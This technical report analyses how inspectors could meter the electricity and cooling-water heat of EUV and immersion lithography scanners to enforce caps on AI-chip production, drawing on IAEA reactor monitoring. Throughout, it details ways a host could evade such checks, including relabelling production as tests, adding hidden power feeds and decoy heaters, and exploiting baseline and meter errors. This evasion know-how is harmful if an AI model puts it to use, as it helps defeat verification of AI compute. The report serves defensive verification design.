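After a major repair, an upgrade or a move, engineers have to requalify the scanner. They tune the source, recalibrate the optics and stages, and expose test wafers, repeating the process until the results meet the specification. This could take from hours to weeks depending on what they changed, and there are no public figures for its energy use. The scanner might draw a heavy load for days without making any product.

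Test and production exposures look the same on a power meter, because the laser delivers the same dose and the stages make the same movements in both cases. After exposure, the fab measures a test wafer and then scraps or recycles it, while a production wafer goes on to the next step. A host could therefore expose production wafers and record them as tests.

Even a modest allowance for testing could let a host pass off production as testing. If an agreement let the host exclude two hours of test exposures a week on each immersion scanner, each scanner could make 550 uncounted wafer passes a week at 275 wafers an hour, or 28,600 a year. If a finished wafer needed 100 immersion passes, a fab with 50 such scanners could make about 14,000 undeclared wafers a year. Counting every exposure towards the cap, and setting the cap high enough to cover normal testing, would be safer because the host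 would gain nothing by relabelling production.

Source tuning is easier to distinguish from production if the laser and the scanner body have their own meters, because a heavy laser load while the stages stand still cannot be production.

### Maintenance

During maintenance, the load depends on the work being done. Engineers isolate the supply to the part they are about to open, but they have good reason to leave the rest of the machine on to keep its optics and frame at a constant temperature. Opening the source vessel on an EUV machine lets in air, which the pumps must then remove along with any moisture. The meter would typically show a drop, then hours or days of partial load, then a rise to near full load as engineers requalify the machine.

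A host could hide production in the final stage of a repair, when the inspector would expect a heavy load. Maintenance records and comparisons with similar repairs on other scanners would help the inspector judge whether the length of that stage was reasonable.

Some equipment runs purely as a backup. Keen and colleagues recommend spare pumping capacity for EUV machines because losing the vacuum would stop production. They also expected "green" modes to save significant energy in the vacuum equipment. A fab that prioritizes uptime might keep its spare pumps running, while another might leave them off until it needs them. Two identical scanners could therefore have different baseline loads for reasons unrelated to the wafers they expose.

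### Mothballing and restarting a scanner

ASML's shipping practice suggests that a suitably packed scanner can survive weeks without running. In 2025 the company sent 17 complete DUV systems to customers by sea, and it is developing containers that would let it ship EUV machines the same way from 2030. A sea voyage can take weeks, and the scanner exposes nothing on the way. If a host that has agreed to stop production argues that its scanners must run from time to time to stay usable, these shipments are evidence against that.

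Keeping an idle scanner in working order depends more on storage conditions than on use. Moisture and organic vapours can leave deposits on the optics, so the host would want to keep them under vacuum or in clean, dry gas. It would also have to drain an immersion scanner's water circuits or keep the water moving, because bacteria grow in standing water. The fluorine in an excimer laser's gas slowly reacts with the chamber, but engineers can replace the gas before restarting. The host can do all of this without exposing wafers.

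Keeping the machine warm and under vacuum is a more reasonable request, because it shortens the restart. To bring back a cold EUV scanner, engineers would have to pump out the vacuum vessels, wait for the optics and frame to reach a stable temperature, melt the tin, tune the source and requalify the machine. An immersion scanner would need purified water, fresh laser gas and a similar period of stabilisation and testing. No manufacturer seems to publish restart times. Installing a new EUV machine usually takes months, but that includes assembly, so restarting one that is already in place should be faster.

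The pumps, heaters and temperature controls of a cold scanner must start well before it can expose its first production wafer, so the meter would give the inspector advance warning, perhaps of days or more. The warning would be much shorter if the host had kept the scanner warm.

The inspector can make up for this by metering the laser's supply separately. Neither type of scanner can expose a wafer without its laser, so the host could disconnect that supply and let the inspector seal the switch while the rest of the machine stayed on. The meter should then read zero, and the inspector would not need to know how much power the warm machine draws. This only works if the laser has its own feed, which is likely for the drive laser of an EUV system but less certain for an immersion scanner. If the host insisted on firing the laser occasionally to keep it in condition, it could do so with an inspector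 present.

### Why the baseline load changes

An inspector could measure a scanner's load in each state when installing the meters and use the readings as a reference. The reference would gradually become unreliable, because the baseline load changes even when the machine is doing the same work.

Software updates can quickly change how much power and cooling a scanner uses while waiting. TSMC's programme was due to reach all of its EUV machines within about four months, which would have made any earlier measurement of their waiting load obsolete. ASML planned to release more productivity software and hydrogen recovery equipment in 2026, and it intends to change how the drive laser uses cooling water in its upcoming NXE:3800F.

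A new laser can have a similar effect on an immersion scanner. Cymer, ASML's light-source subsidiary, introduced an immersion laser that used 15 percent less power than its earlier models, according to *ArF Immersion Light Source* (2014). The Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton announces the same reduction for a redesigned laser chamber in *レーザー効率は1.2倍と大幅にアップ、消費電力は15%削減*. On a laser that draws 70 kW, a 15 percent reduction would save about 10 kW, or 6 to 7 percent of the scanner's total load. A replacement could also raise the load, because Gigaphoton puts the light output of lasers in high-volume production at 60 watts and the latest requirement at 120 watts.

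The load can change without any upgrade. As the gas in an excimer laser ages, the laser needs a higher voltage to produce the same pulse, until engineers refresh the gas. One patent, *Laser unit and non-transitory computer-readable storage medium*, describes an energy-saving operation that depends on the condition of the gas. The same exposures might therefore use slightly different amounts of electricity from one week to the next.

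Fabs also change how they run the equipment around the scanner. In 2025, TSMC introduced a sleep mode on 2,444 electrically heated scrubbers, which treat exhaust gases from process tools. Backup units had stayed at 700 to 1,000°C in case the main unit failed. The change saved 85 million kWh, or an average of about 4 kW per unit if that is an annual figure. SEMATECH estimated that newer vacuum pumps with a slower idle speed could cut the peak demand of a fab with 600 pumps by 0.5 MW, or less than 1 kW per pump. A few kilowatts hardly matter compared with the power draw of an EUV drive laser, but they could matter for an immersion scanner if its meter also covers such equipment.

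A host could exploit these changes by letting the inspector measure the baseline with every energy-saving feature switched off, then secretly turning them on. The inspector would subtract too much energy for waiting and attribute too little to exposure. For example, if an EUV machine spends half its time exposing at 910 kW and half asleep at 470 kW, an inspector who still uses an old sleeping load of 510 kW will underestimate exposure time by about 10 percent.

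The meter offers some protection against a reference baseline that is too high. If the reading stays below the baseline, the baseline is wrong, and the inspector could lower it to match. But a busy host might rarely let the scanner settle at its lowest load, so inspectors would also need to repeat the reference measurements after each upgrade or major repair, and at unannounced times in between.

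## What does metering the cooling water add?

A heat meter on the cooling water gives the inspector a second measurement of the energy a scanner uses. It is less accurate than an electricity meter and responds more slowly, so its main use is to check the electricity meter's readings. If the host powers part of the scanner through a cable that bypasses the electricity meter, that part still heats the water, and the two readings no longer match.

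### Where the heat goes

Over an hour, almost all the electricity that enters a scanner leaves it as heat. The wafers carry very little energy away, and the machine can store little. Its motors speed up the stages and then slow them down again, the mirrors and lenses warm up as they absorb light, and even the few watts of EUV light that reach the wafer become heat. The scanner's own temperature hardly changes. Warming ten tonnes of steel by 0.1 °C would absorb only the energy that a 1 MW load uses in about half a second.

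The heat can leave in the process cooling water, the surrounding air or the exhaust gas. Manufacturers don't appear to publish the split for any scanner, but a rough calculation suggests that water takes most of it. Air that passes through a cabinet at 1,000 cubic metres an hour and leaves 5 °C warmer removes only about 1.7 kW, so removing 1 MW this way would take roughly 600,000 cubic metres an hour. Designers also have reason to keep heat out of the cleanroom air, because the scanner is very sensitive to temperature. Power supplies and electronics in the sub-fab may still lose a noticeable share of their heat to the air.

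Exhaust gas carries away even less. If hydrogen leaves an EUV machine 100 °C warmer than it arrived, each 100 litres a minute removes about 0.2 kW. Burning the same flow in the exhaust treatment, however, would release about 18 kW. This energy comes from the gas and does not pass through an electricity meter, so an inspector comparing heat with electricity should exclude the exhaust treatment's cooling water.

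### From flow and temperature to kilowatts

A heat meter consists of a flow sensor, a temperature sensor on the supply pipe, another on the return pipe, and a calculator that combines their signals:

*Q* = *ρ* × *c* × *q* × Δ*T*

Here *Q* is the heat removed in watts, *ρ* is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), and *c* is its specific heat, the 4,186 joules it takes to warm one kilogram by 1 °C. In the same equation, *q* is the flow in cubic metres per second and Δ*T* is the temperature rise between supply and return.

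Suppose an EUV system puts 1 MW into water that warms by 10 °C. The flow must then be

*q* = 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,186 × 10) = 0.0239 cubic metres per second,

or about 1,430 litres a minute. An immersion scanner that puts 100 kW into its water would need about 143 litres a minute for the same rise. ASML and Nikon do not appear to publish cooling-water flows for either type of machine, so the 10 °C rise is only an assumption. The host should have the real figures in its installation documents, and the inspector could check them with the meter.

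An error in the measured temperature rise causes an equal percentage error in the heat reading. If the true rise is 10 °C and the sensors are wrong by 0.1 °C, the heat reading is wrong by 1 percent, which is 10 kW for the EUV system and 1 kW for the immersion scanner. If the fab pumped the water five times as fast, the rise would be 2 °C, and the same 0.1 °C would cause a 5 percent error.

The formula also assumes that the liquid is pure water. If the host added antifreeze, which lowers the heat capacity, the meter would read too high. Inspectors would need to sample the liquid occasionally.

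### Permitted errors

Heat meters are common in district heating, where suppliers use them to bill customers, and there are legal standards for their accuracy. OIML's *Heat meters* (2002) is a model regulation from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, which based it on the European standard EN 1434. It adds up separate allowances for the calculator, the temperature sensors and the flow sensor. For a class 2 meter, the middle of its three accuracy classes, these are:

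- calculator: 0.5 + Δ*T*min/Δ*T* percent
- temperature sensors: 0.5 + 3 × Δ*T*min/Δ*T* percent
- flow sensor: 2 + 0.02 × *q*p/*q* percent, up to a maximum of 5 percent

Δ*T*min is the smallest temperature rise for which the maker rates the meter, and *q*p is the highest flow it can measure continuously. OIML prefers a Δ*T*min of 3 °C. The table applies these formulas to a class 2 meter running at its full rated flow. The last column shows the limit for meters already in use, which OIML sets at twice the original limit where national rules make that distinction.

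| Temperature rise | Flow to remove 1 MW (litres/min) | Flow to remove 100 kW (litres/min) | Permitted error when tested | Permitted error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 1,430 | 143 | 4.2% | 8.4% |
| 5 °C | 2,870 | 287 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| 3 °C | 4,780 | 478 | 7.0% | 14.0% |

At a 10 °C rise, the legal limits allow the EUV system's heat reading to be wrong by 42 kW when the meter is new and 84 kW later. For the immersion scanner, the limits are 4.2 and 8.4 kW. A carefully chosen heat meter should do better. A meter rated down to a 1 °C rise would have a limit of 3.4 percent in the first row instead of 4.2. Electricity meters are far more accurate, with common accuracy classes of 0.2 and 0.5 percent.

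The temperature sensors have to stay together as a pair. OIML lets a single sensor depart from the standard curve by up to 2 °C but sets a much tighter limit on the difference between the two sensors in a pair. An inspector who replaced only one sensor could in principle introduce an error of up to 4 °C, which would make the heat reading useless.

A heat meter is least useful when the load is very small. If water kept flowing through a disconnected scanner and lost 4 bar of pressure, friction alone would warm it by about 0.1 °C. At 1,430 litres a minute, the meter would register this as a load of nearly 10 kW. The rise is also far below the smallest temperature difference for which OIML rates any heat meter. To confirm a shutdown, it would be simpler to close the water valve, seal it and check that the flow stays at zero.

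### Time lag

Heat takes time to pass from the laser or motors into the water, perhaps through a heat exchanger and a tank, and then along the pipe to the meter's return sensor. The sensor also takes time to warm up. OIML defines a meter's response time as the time it takes to register half of a sudden change, so the full change takes longer to appear.

The water in a 1,000-litre tank would take 42 seconds to pass through the EUV system in the example and seven minutes to pass through the immersion scanner. Scanners expose a wafer every 11 to 16 seconds, so the tank would mix the heat from many wafers. The heat meter could still show a long pause. If the EUV system's drive laser switched off and the system's load fell by 400 kW, the temperature rise would settle at about 6 °C instead of 10 °C. Comparing hourly averages from the heat and electricity meters would remove most of the effect of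 the lag.

### In-line and clamp-on sensors

An in-line flow sensor sits inside the pipe, so the host has to stop the water and cut into the pipework to fit it. The host would worry about leaks, contamination and any change in pressure or flow. OIML limits the pressure loss across a heat meter to 0.25 bar at its rated flow, but even that loss may matter if the cooling system has little pressure to spare.

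A clamp-on sensor avoids this by measuring through the pipe wall. It sends ultrasonic pulses with and against the flow and calculates the water's speed from the difference in their travel times. *Feedwater flow measurement and experience using clamp-on transit-time ultrasonic flow meter* reports an uncertainty of about ±0.63 percent for one such system on the feedwater pipes of nuclear power plants. The plants' operators had a strong financial reason to install the meters carefully, so a typical installation on a narrow fab pipe might be less accurate. The meter multiplies the water's speed by the pipe's cross-sectional area to get the flow rate, so an error of 1 percent in the inner diameter causes an error of about 2 percent in the flow rate.

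Temperature is harder to measure from outside the pipe, because a strapped-on sensor also picks up some of the room's temperature. SIST (2022), the edition of EN 1434 from Slovenia's standards body, excludes surface-mounted temperature sensors, so a fully clamp-on heat meter would need its own approval and calibration. A reasonable compromise would be to clamp on the flow sensor but put the temperature sensors in pockets that reach into the water. The host could fit the pockets during scheduled maintenance.

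### Which pipe to meter

The best place for a heat meter is on the scanner's own branch of the fab's cooling loop. Water from several machines mixes in the return main, so a meter there records only their combined heat. Ten immersion scanners might together put 1 MW into the main, an average of 100 kW each. An 8.4 percent error in measuring that total would be 84 kW, which is most of one scanner's heat.

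The inspector can usually stay out of the scanner's internal cooling circuit. *Liquid to Liquid Ambient Cooling Systems for Semiconductor Tools* gives ±0.001 °C as a typical temperature stability requirement for lithography, compared with ±0.1 °C for etching, and few hosts would let an outsider put sensors into a circuit that sensitive. Exentec's *Cooling Water Cabinets* describes equipment that separates the fab's cooling circuit from the tool's and fills the tool's circuit with ultrapure water. Where a fab has such a cabinet, the inspector could meter the pipes on the fab's side, because the scanner's heat must pass into the fab's circuit to reach the chilled-water plant.

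The electricity and heat meters must cover the same equipment. If the cabinet contains a refrigeration unit, the electricity that runs it also ends up as heat in the fab's water. A unit that used 1 kW to move every 3 kW of heat would add 33 kW to a 100 kW load, and an inspector who had not metered its supply might mistake the extra heat for power from a hidden cable. An EUV system probably also has several cooling-water branches to meter, because its laser and pumps sit on a different floor from the scanner. ASML's plans for the drive laser on the NXE:3800F involve both low- and high-temperature cooling water, which suggests a single laser can have two supplies.

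The chilled-water plant's electricity use would be very weak evidence of scanner use, because the plant serves the whole site and uses different amounts of electricity to remove the same heat on different days. Nguyen describes a "dual-cooled" arrangement in SEMI's S23 guide, in which outdoor towers do as much of the cooling as the weather allows and refrigeration does the rest. In cold weather, the plant's electricity use could fall sharply even if every scanner were running at full load.

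### Warmer cooling water

Fabs are starting to use warmer cooling water. In ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024), the engineer Ton van der Net explains that, with redesigned cooling features, customers could use warmer water and rely less on chillers. ASML says warmer water has become an industry standard for future fabs.

The expected saving of about 100 kW per EUV system would presumably come mostly from the chillers, so neither the heat meter nor the electricity meter would register it. An inspector who expected the heat reading to fall by 100 kW could wrongly conclude that the host had hidden something.

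But some readings would change. Warmer pipes lose more heat to the room, or absorb less from it, so the share of heat carried by the water could shift slightly. If the fab also raised the flow and accepted a smaller temperature rise, the meter's percentage error would grow, as the table shows. On a machine with two water supplies, some heat might move from the colder supply to the warmer one, which would change both readings but not their total. Such a conversion is another reason to repeat the reference measurements.

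### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors already use coolant measurements to check what a host has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors some research reactors because they can produce plutonium, and a reactor that produces more heat can produce more plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor it uses for this. Sensors on the reactor's primary cooling loop measure the water's temperature and, using ultrasound, its flow. A computer uses these measurements to calculate the reactor's power and total energy output, which inspectors compare with the operator's declaration.

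The monitor runs without an inspector present. Like the IAEA's other unattended systems, it has a tamper-indicating cabinet and a backup power supply, and the agency tests such systems for at least 90 days before installing them. Operators of research reactors often rearrange the core, which changes the radiation around it. This is one reason for measuring heat, since the measurement doesn't depend on that radiation.

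Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, explain that an operator could run a reactor harder or longer than declared and falsify the operating history, because many research reactors can run above their official power and many don't run around the clock. Scanner inspectors would face much the same problem with undeclared night shifts and forged logs. In both cases, the energy reading sets an upper limit on production.

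Reid and colleagues found that the IAEA had used this method at only a "limited number" of high-power research reactors, with "some success". They say that more investment could make the systems more capable and practical. They also want the agency to consider extending power monitoring to smaller reactors, since its criteria had concentrated on those above 25 MW. In 2019, the agency was still promoting the monitor. According to the IAEA's *Verifying the Research*, inspectors can use the monitor's estimate of plutonium production to decide how often to visit. The IAEA doesn't appear to have published the monitor's accuracy.

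A scanner produces much less heat than most of these reactors, but that alone shouldn't prevent the method from working. Fishman (2024) describes the same calculation for a 5 MW research reactor at McMaster University. In *The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR*, Al Anid (2025) combined experiments with computer modelling to determine the output of a reactor rated at only about 20 kW. Al Anid lists compliance with IAEA safeguards among the reasons for the work.

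A bigger difference between reactors and scanners is how much heat they produce when idle. When a reactor shuts down, its heat output falls within days to a small fraction of full power, so sustained high heat is strong evidence that it is running. A scanner can produce hundreds of kilowatts of heat without exposing any wafers. But an inspector can also meter the electricity that the scanner turns into heat, whereas a reactor's heat comes from its fuel.

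### Comparing heat with electricity

The inspector would first run both meters while the scanner exposes wafers, idles and sleeps, and note how much of the electricity appears as heat in the water in each state. Afterwards, the inspector would look only for changes in the relationship between electricity and heat, which removes much of the heat meter's constant error.

Suppose an EUV system draws 910 kW while exposing wafers and 510 kW in sleep mode, and 90 percent of the energy reaches the cooling water in both states. The heat meter should read about 820 kW during exposure and 460 kW during sleep. If the electricity meter shows 510 kW while the heat meter shows 820 kW, the extra 360 kW of heat implies about 400 kW of unmetered electricity, which is what the drive laser would use if the host had moved it to a hidden cable.

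Excess heat on this scale would be strong evidence of an unmetered energy source, because the water could not warm up this much without one. But it would not prove that the scanner had made chips. The host might have connected other equipment to the same water branch, or one of the meters might be faulty. The inspector could trace the pipes, test the sensors and ask the host to switch off the scanner to see whether the extra heat disappears.

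Smaller discrepancies are harder to interpret. At the 8.4 percent error limit for a meter in use, a reading of 820 kW could be wrong by about 69 kW. If the host moved 69 kW of pumps and electronics to another supply after the reference test, the electricity meter would not record about 1,650 kWh a day. In an estimate based on the daily total, that would hide about four hours of exposure, or 950 wafer passes at the NXE:3800E's rated speed. Hourly readings would make the exposure harder to hide, because they would show each 400 kW step as the laser switched on and off. On an immersion scanner with 100 kW of heat, the same percentage is only 8.4 kW, so a hidden supply delivering 50 kW to the laser would be obvious.

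A heat reading that is too low has more possible explanations. The host may be using some of the metered electricity for other equipment, or sending heat into the air or a hidden cooling loop. Dirt on a temperature sensor or air bubbles in front of an ultrasonic sensor could also cause a low reading. A low reading might expose a crude decoy load, such as an electric heater that draws 400 kW in the sub-fab and warms the air there. The host could avoid the low reading by cooling the heater with water from the scanner's own branch, and both meters would then show the expected load.

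If the readings agree, the metered energy probably passed through the metered water, but the inspector still can't tell which machine used it or what for. An EUV scanner with its laser on and no wafers to expose could produce almost the same pair of readings as one in production. Separate heat meters on the laser and the scanner body could help a little, since the body should produce less heat when its stages stand still. That difference may be too small for a heat meter to measure reliably, and nobody appears to have published data on it.

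## How precise do the meters need to be?

A meter that is wrong by 10 percent can still show that a scanner is off, but an inspector needs much better precision to enforce a cap on wafer passes. To keep the host from hiding more than 1 percent of an EUV machine's capacity, the total error has to stay below about 0.3 percent of the load. Good electricity meters can achieve this. The baseline load is the harder problem, because the inspector has to subtract it before counting wafers, and it can change by several percent.

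### The tolerance for each question

A crude meter is enough to confirm that a scanner is disconnected. If the host keeps the scanner warm or in use, what matters is the size of the error compared with the load contrast, the difference in power between exposing wafers and not exposing them:

hidden share of capacity = error in kW / load contrast in kW

Suppose an EUV machine draws 400 kW more when exposing wafers than in sleep mode, and the inspector's estimate could be wrong by 40 kW. The host could then expose wafers for six minutes in every hour, or 23 passes at 230 wafers an hour, without pushing the hourly average outside the margin of error. An inspector comparing the meter with the exposure log would still easily catch an undeclared night shift at full speed, because the reading would be 400 kW too high for hours.

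A cap requires more precise meters because small amounts of hidden production add up over a year. Limiting hidden production to 1 percent of capacity requires keeping the error below 4 kW on a machine that draws 1,260 kW, or about 0.3 percent. On an immersion scanner that draws 160 kW with a contrast of 40 kW, the limit would be 0.4 kW, or 0.25 percent. If the contrast were only 10 kW, the limit would be 0.06 percent, which is more precise than the best standard class of meter can achieve.

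### Electricity meters and current transformers

Two main sets of standards define accuracy classes for electricity meters. *Electricity metering equipment* (2020), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has similar classes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which require a meter to be accurate to within that percentage at full load. The ANSI classes used to have their own standard, C12.20, which is now part of the broader C12.1-2024.

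The percentage in a meter's accuracy class applies only under good conditions. An early edition of C12.20, ANSI (1997), allowed errors of 0.4 percent for a class 0.2 meter and 1 percent for a class 0.5 meter at very light loads. It also allowed further deviations when conditions changed. For example, a class 0.5 meter's reading could shift by another 0.6 percent at normal loads if the current was far out of step with the voltage, and a 10 percent change in voltage could add 0.2 percent. A scanner may draw current differently when its laser is on, so the meter's error could differ between the laser-on and laser-off readings that the inspector is comparing.

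The IEC standard covers type tests, in which a laboratory checks samples of a design, so an inspector would still have to test the meter installed on the scanner's cable and retest it over the years. Field tests have often been looser than the laboratory classes. According to *ANSI Standards Update* (Hardy, 2020), many utilities historically used a 2 percent threshold for every meter they tested in the field. A newer ANSI technical paper, C12.29, bases the tolerance on the meter's class and operating conditions. A 2 percent error would be fine for checking a shutdown, but on an EUV machine it amounts to 25 kW, which is 6 percent of capacity if the contrast is 400 kW.

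An EUV system's current is too large to pass through an ordinary meter, so each cable runs through a current transformer, a ring-shaped device that produces a much smaller, proportional current, often 5 amps at full scale. The transformer has its own accuracy class. If a class 0.5 meter and a class 0.5 transformer both read low by the most their class allows, the combined error is about 1 percent.

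The transformer also has to suit the load. IEC specifies the accuracy of standard current transformers from 5 percent of their nominal current upwards, and of a special type, with an "S" in its class, from 1 percent. On a 2,000-amp cable at 400 volts, those thresholds are about 70 kW and 14 kW, so an inspector who wanted to measure a nearly idle scanner accurately would choose the special type. Detecting that something is on is easier. The 1997 ANSI text required a common size of meter to keep registering at 0.01 amps, which would be just under 3 kW through a 2,000-to-5-amp transformer.

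Using the fab's existing protective relays, which disconnect a circuit when a fault occurs, would save money on meters but would not be precise enough. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), which examines whether electricity data could reveal hidden AI hardware, gives the tolerances of several relays. One relay can be wrong by 0.2 percent of the transformer's rated current, however small the actual load is. For an immersion scanner drawing 200 amps through a transformer rated for 2,000, this error would be nearly 3 kW, or 2 percent of the load. With a contrast of 40 kW, the host could hide about 7 percent of the scanner's capacity.

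Distorted current is another possible source of error. Laser power supplies and motor drives can draw current in bursts, but the 1997 ANSI tests used a supply with no more than 3 percent distortion. The 2015 edition added tests with distorted waveforms, according to PowerPulse's *NEMA Publishes Revised ANSI Standard for Electricity Meters*. In 2020 the IEC added tests for rapid changes in load and for disturbances between 2 and 150 kilohertz, according to *Electricity metering equipment* (2020), a catalogue entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. An EUV source fires at 50,000 droplets a second, or 50 kilohertz, which is within that range. Filters in the power supplies should keep most of this disturbance off the incoming cables.

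Scanner makers don't appear to publish the waveform of the current their machines draw, and nobody seems to have measured a meter's error on a scanner. An inspector could measure the error on site by temporarily connecting a laboratory-grade power analyser alongside the meter and comparing their readings while the scanner is exposing wafers, idle and in sleep mode.

### From energy to wafer passes

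To estimate production from a meter reading, the inspector subtracts the baseline energy and divides the remainder by the extra energy each wafer pass takes:

*N* = (*E* − *BT*) / *e*

Here *N* is the number of wafer passes, *E* the measured energy, *B* the baseline load and *T* the length of the period in hours. The extra energy per pass, *e*, is the load contrast divided by the throughput.

As an example, take an NXE:3800E at its published 1.26 MW and 230 wafers an hour, and use the 400 kW drive-laser saving as an illustrative load contrast. The example treats the whole 1.26 MW as if it passed through the meter, although a real meter would show less. The baseline load is then 860 kW, and the extra energy per pass is

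*e* = 400 / 230 = 1.74 kWh.

In a day of nonstop exposure, the machine would use 30,240 kWh. The baseline accounts for 20,640 kWh, and the remaining 9,600 kWh corresponds to 5,520 passes, or about 1.74 kWh per pass. This is less than a third of the published 5.5 kWh per pass, because the published figure includes the pumps, electronics and other loads that run anyway.

If the meter always reads 0.5 percent low, it misses 6.3 kW. That adds up to 151 kWh a day, enough to hide about 87 passes, or 1.6 percent of capacity. A class 0.2 meter reading 0.2 percent low could hide about 35 passes, and a class 0.1 meter reading 0.1 percent low could hide about 17.

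An error in the baseline is more serious than an error in the meter. If the inspector thinks the machine draws 860 kW between exposures but the host has reduced this by 5 percent, perhaps with a new energy-saving feature, the inspector subtracts 43 kW too much. Over a day, that hides about 590 passes, or 11 percent of capacity. Replacing the class 0.5 meter with a perfect one would not reveal any of them.

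Both errors are smaller with a more realistic load at the machine's terminals. If the scanner draws 910 kW while exposing and 510 kW otherwise, as TSMC's figures roughly suggest, the 0.5 percent error hides 63 passes a day and the 5 percent baseline error hides about 350.

Inspectors' figure for the extra energy per pass can also be wrong. ASML (2025) credits software improvements with raising the NXE:3800E's throughput from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. If the load contrast stayed at 400 kW, an inspector who didn't know about the upgrade would use 1.82 kWh per pass and miss 240 passes in a day of nonstop exposure. Unlike the baseline error, this error shrinks when the machine exposes fewer wafers. ASML hopes to reduce the total energy per pass to 4.7 kWh by 2027, so inspectors would have to keep updating their figure for the extra energy.

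### The same estimate for immersion scanners

There is no published load contrast for an immersion scanner, so the table includes four possible values. It assumes a machine that draws 160 kW and exposes 295 wafers an hour, like the NXT:2100i. At that rate, the machine could make 7,080 passes a day. The highest contrast, 70 kW, is roughly what the inspector might see if the laser switched off completely between exposures.

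| Assumed load contrast | Extra energy per pass | Passes hidden per day by a 0.5% meter error | Passes hidden per day by a 5% baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 0.03 kWh | 570 (8%) | 5,310 (75%) |
| 20 kW | 0.07 kWh | 280 (4%) | 2,480 (35%) |
| 40 kW | 0.14 kWh | 140 (2%) | 1,060 (15%) |
| 70 kW | 0.24 kWh | 80 (1.1%) | 460 (6%) |

Metering works about as well on an immersion scanner as on an EUV machine if the contrast is high. If it is low, the estimate becomes almost useless, because a baseline error of a few kilowatts could hide most of a day's production. One piece of support equipment, such as a pump or a small heater, draws about that much.

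ASML's published figures are too coarse to determine which row applies. They are rounded to the nearest 10 kW, and that rounding alone could be larger than the error in the last column. Measuring a scanner's power with an ordinary class 0.5 meter, for an hour while it is waiting and an hour while it is exposing wafers, would be enough to determine the row.

### How many AI chips could the errors hide?

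Converting passes into chips also requires the number of passes per finished wafer and the number of working chips on each wafer. Chipmakers generally keep both numbers confidential, so the following figures are assumptions.

A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 large AI chips of 800 square millimetres each. For a fab with EUV machines, we assume 20 EUV passes per wafer and 40 working chips. For a fab that uses only immersion scanners, we assume 100 passes per wafer and a yield of 20 percent, or 12 working chips. That yield is the low estimate that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. The immersion rows use a load contrast of 40 kW.

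| Scanner and error | Wafers per day | Chips per day | Wafers per year | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, 0.5% meter error | 4 | 170 | 1,600 | 63,000 |
| EUV, 5% baseline error | 30 | 1,200 | 10,800 | 433,000 |
| Immersion, 0.5% meter error | 1.4 | 17 | 520 | 6,200 |
| Immersion, 5% baseline error | 11 | 130 | 3,900 | 47,000 |

These numbers are for a single scanner whose host exploits the whole error every day, and they would change in proportion to the assumptions. The EUV figures would be four times as high if a wafer needed only five EUV passes, which is closer to the "handful" of EUV layers that Tom's Hardware describes for TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

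Even the smallest EUV error is large compared with the limits in some treaty proposals. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require parties to register any cluster above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and an operator could hide ten times that many chips in a day with the EUV machine in the first row. Parshall estimates that a covert developer would need about 20,000 H100s to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. If the hidden chips were as powerful as H100s, an operator could hide that many in about four months in the first row's case and 17 days in the second's.

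A host would find it harder to exploit the errors than the table suggests, because each wafer also needs passes on other metered machines. Suppose a wafer takes 20 EUV passes and 60 immersion passes. Hiding 30 wafers a day would also require hiding 1,800 immersion passes, more than a 5 percent baseline error on one immersion scanner would cover at a 40 kW contrast. The host would need similar errors on at least two immersion scanners, and the metered machine with the least room for hidden work would limit how many wafers it could hide. The host would also have to package the chips and obtain memory for them, which gives inspectors other places to look.

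Small meter errors can add up across a large fab. If 50 immersion scanners each had a meter that read 0.5 percent low, the host could hide 7,000 passes a day across the fab. Errors in separately made meters should partly cancel, so the likely total error would be about seven times that of one scanner (the square root of 50) rather than 50 times. This would offer less protection if the host learned which meters read low and moved its undeclared work to those scanners.

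### Random errors and steady ones

Whether an error averages out matters more than its size on any given day. Suppose each hourly reading from an EUV machine is too high or too low at random by 1 percent, or about 12.6 kWh. These errors partly cancel, so their total over *n* hours grows only with the square root of *n*, whereas the total from a steady error of the same size grows in proportion to *n*.

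| Period | Passes hidden by a random 1% hourly error (typical) | Passes hidden by a steady 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 7 |
| 1 day | 35 | 170 |
| 1 year | 680 | 63,000 |

After a year, the random error amounts to about 34 wafers and the steady error to more than 3,000. The calculation assumes that each hour's error is independent of the last. An error that follows the room temperature through the seasons would accumulate like a steady error for months.

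Much of a meter's steady error cancels if the inspector uses the same meter for every measurement. Suppose the meter reads 0.5 percent low at every load. Its measurements of the scanner's baseline and the extra energy per pass will also be 0.5 percent low, so the errors in *E*, *B* and *e* cancel exactly in the formula, and the estimated number of passes is correct. The 87 hidden passes in the earlier example arise only if the inspector takes the baseline from another source, such as the manufacturer's data, or if the meter drifts after the reference measurements.

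There is some evidence that good meters are steadier than their class suggests. Parshall compared two class 0.5 meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology and found that they agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy. Their agreement doesn't rule out an error that both share or show how much they would drift in ten years. But if a scanner's meter were steady to 0.02 percent after its reference measurements, the remaining error would hide only three or four passes a day on the NXE:3800E.

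The baseline can become outdated because the scanner's load changes after upgrades, repairs and adjustments. A meter reading alone cannot show whether a 10 kW drop came from a more efficient pump or from fewer exposures. An inspector with a limited budget should therefore buy a class 0.2 or 0.5 meter and spend the rest on repeating the reference measurements.

### False alarms and missed cheating

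Suppose the inspector compares the host's log with the meter every day and raises an alarm when the machine has used more energy than the logged work requires. The two will never match exactly, even if the host is honest, so the inspector has to choose how large a discrepancy to tolerate. A smaller tolerance catches more cheating but also causes more false alarms.

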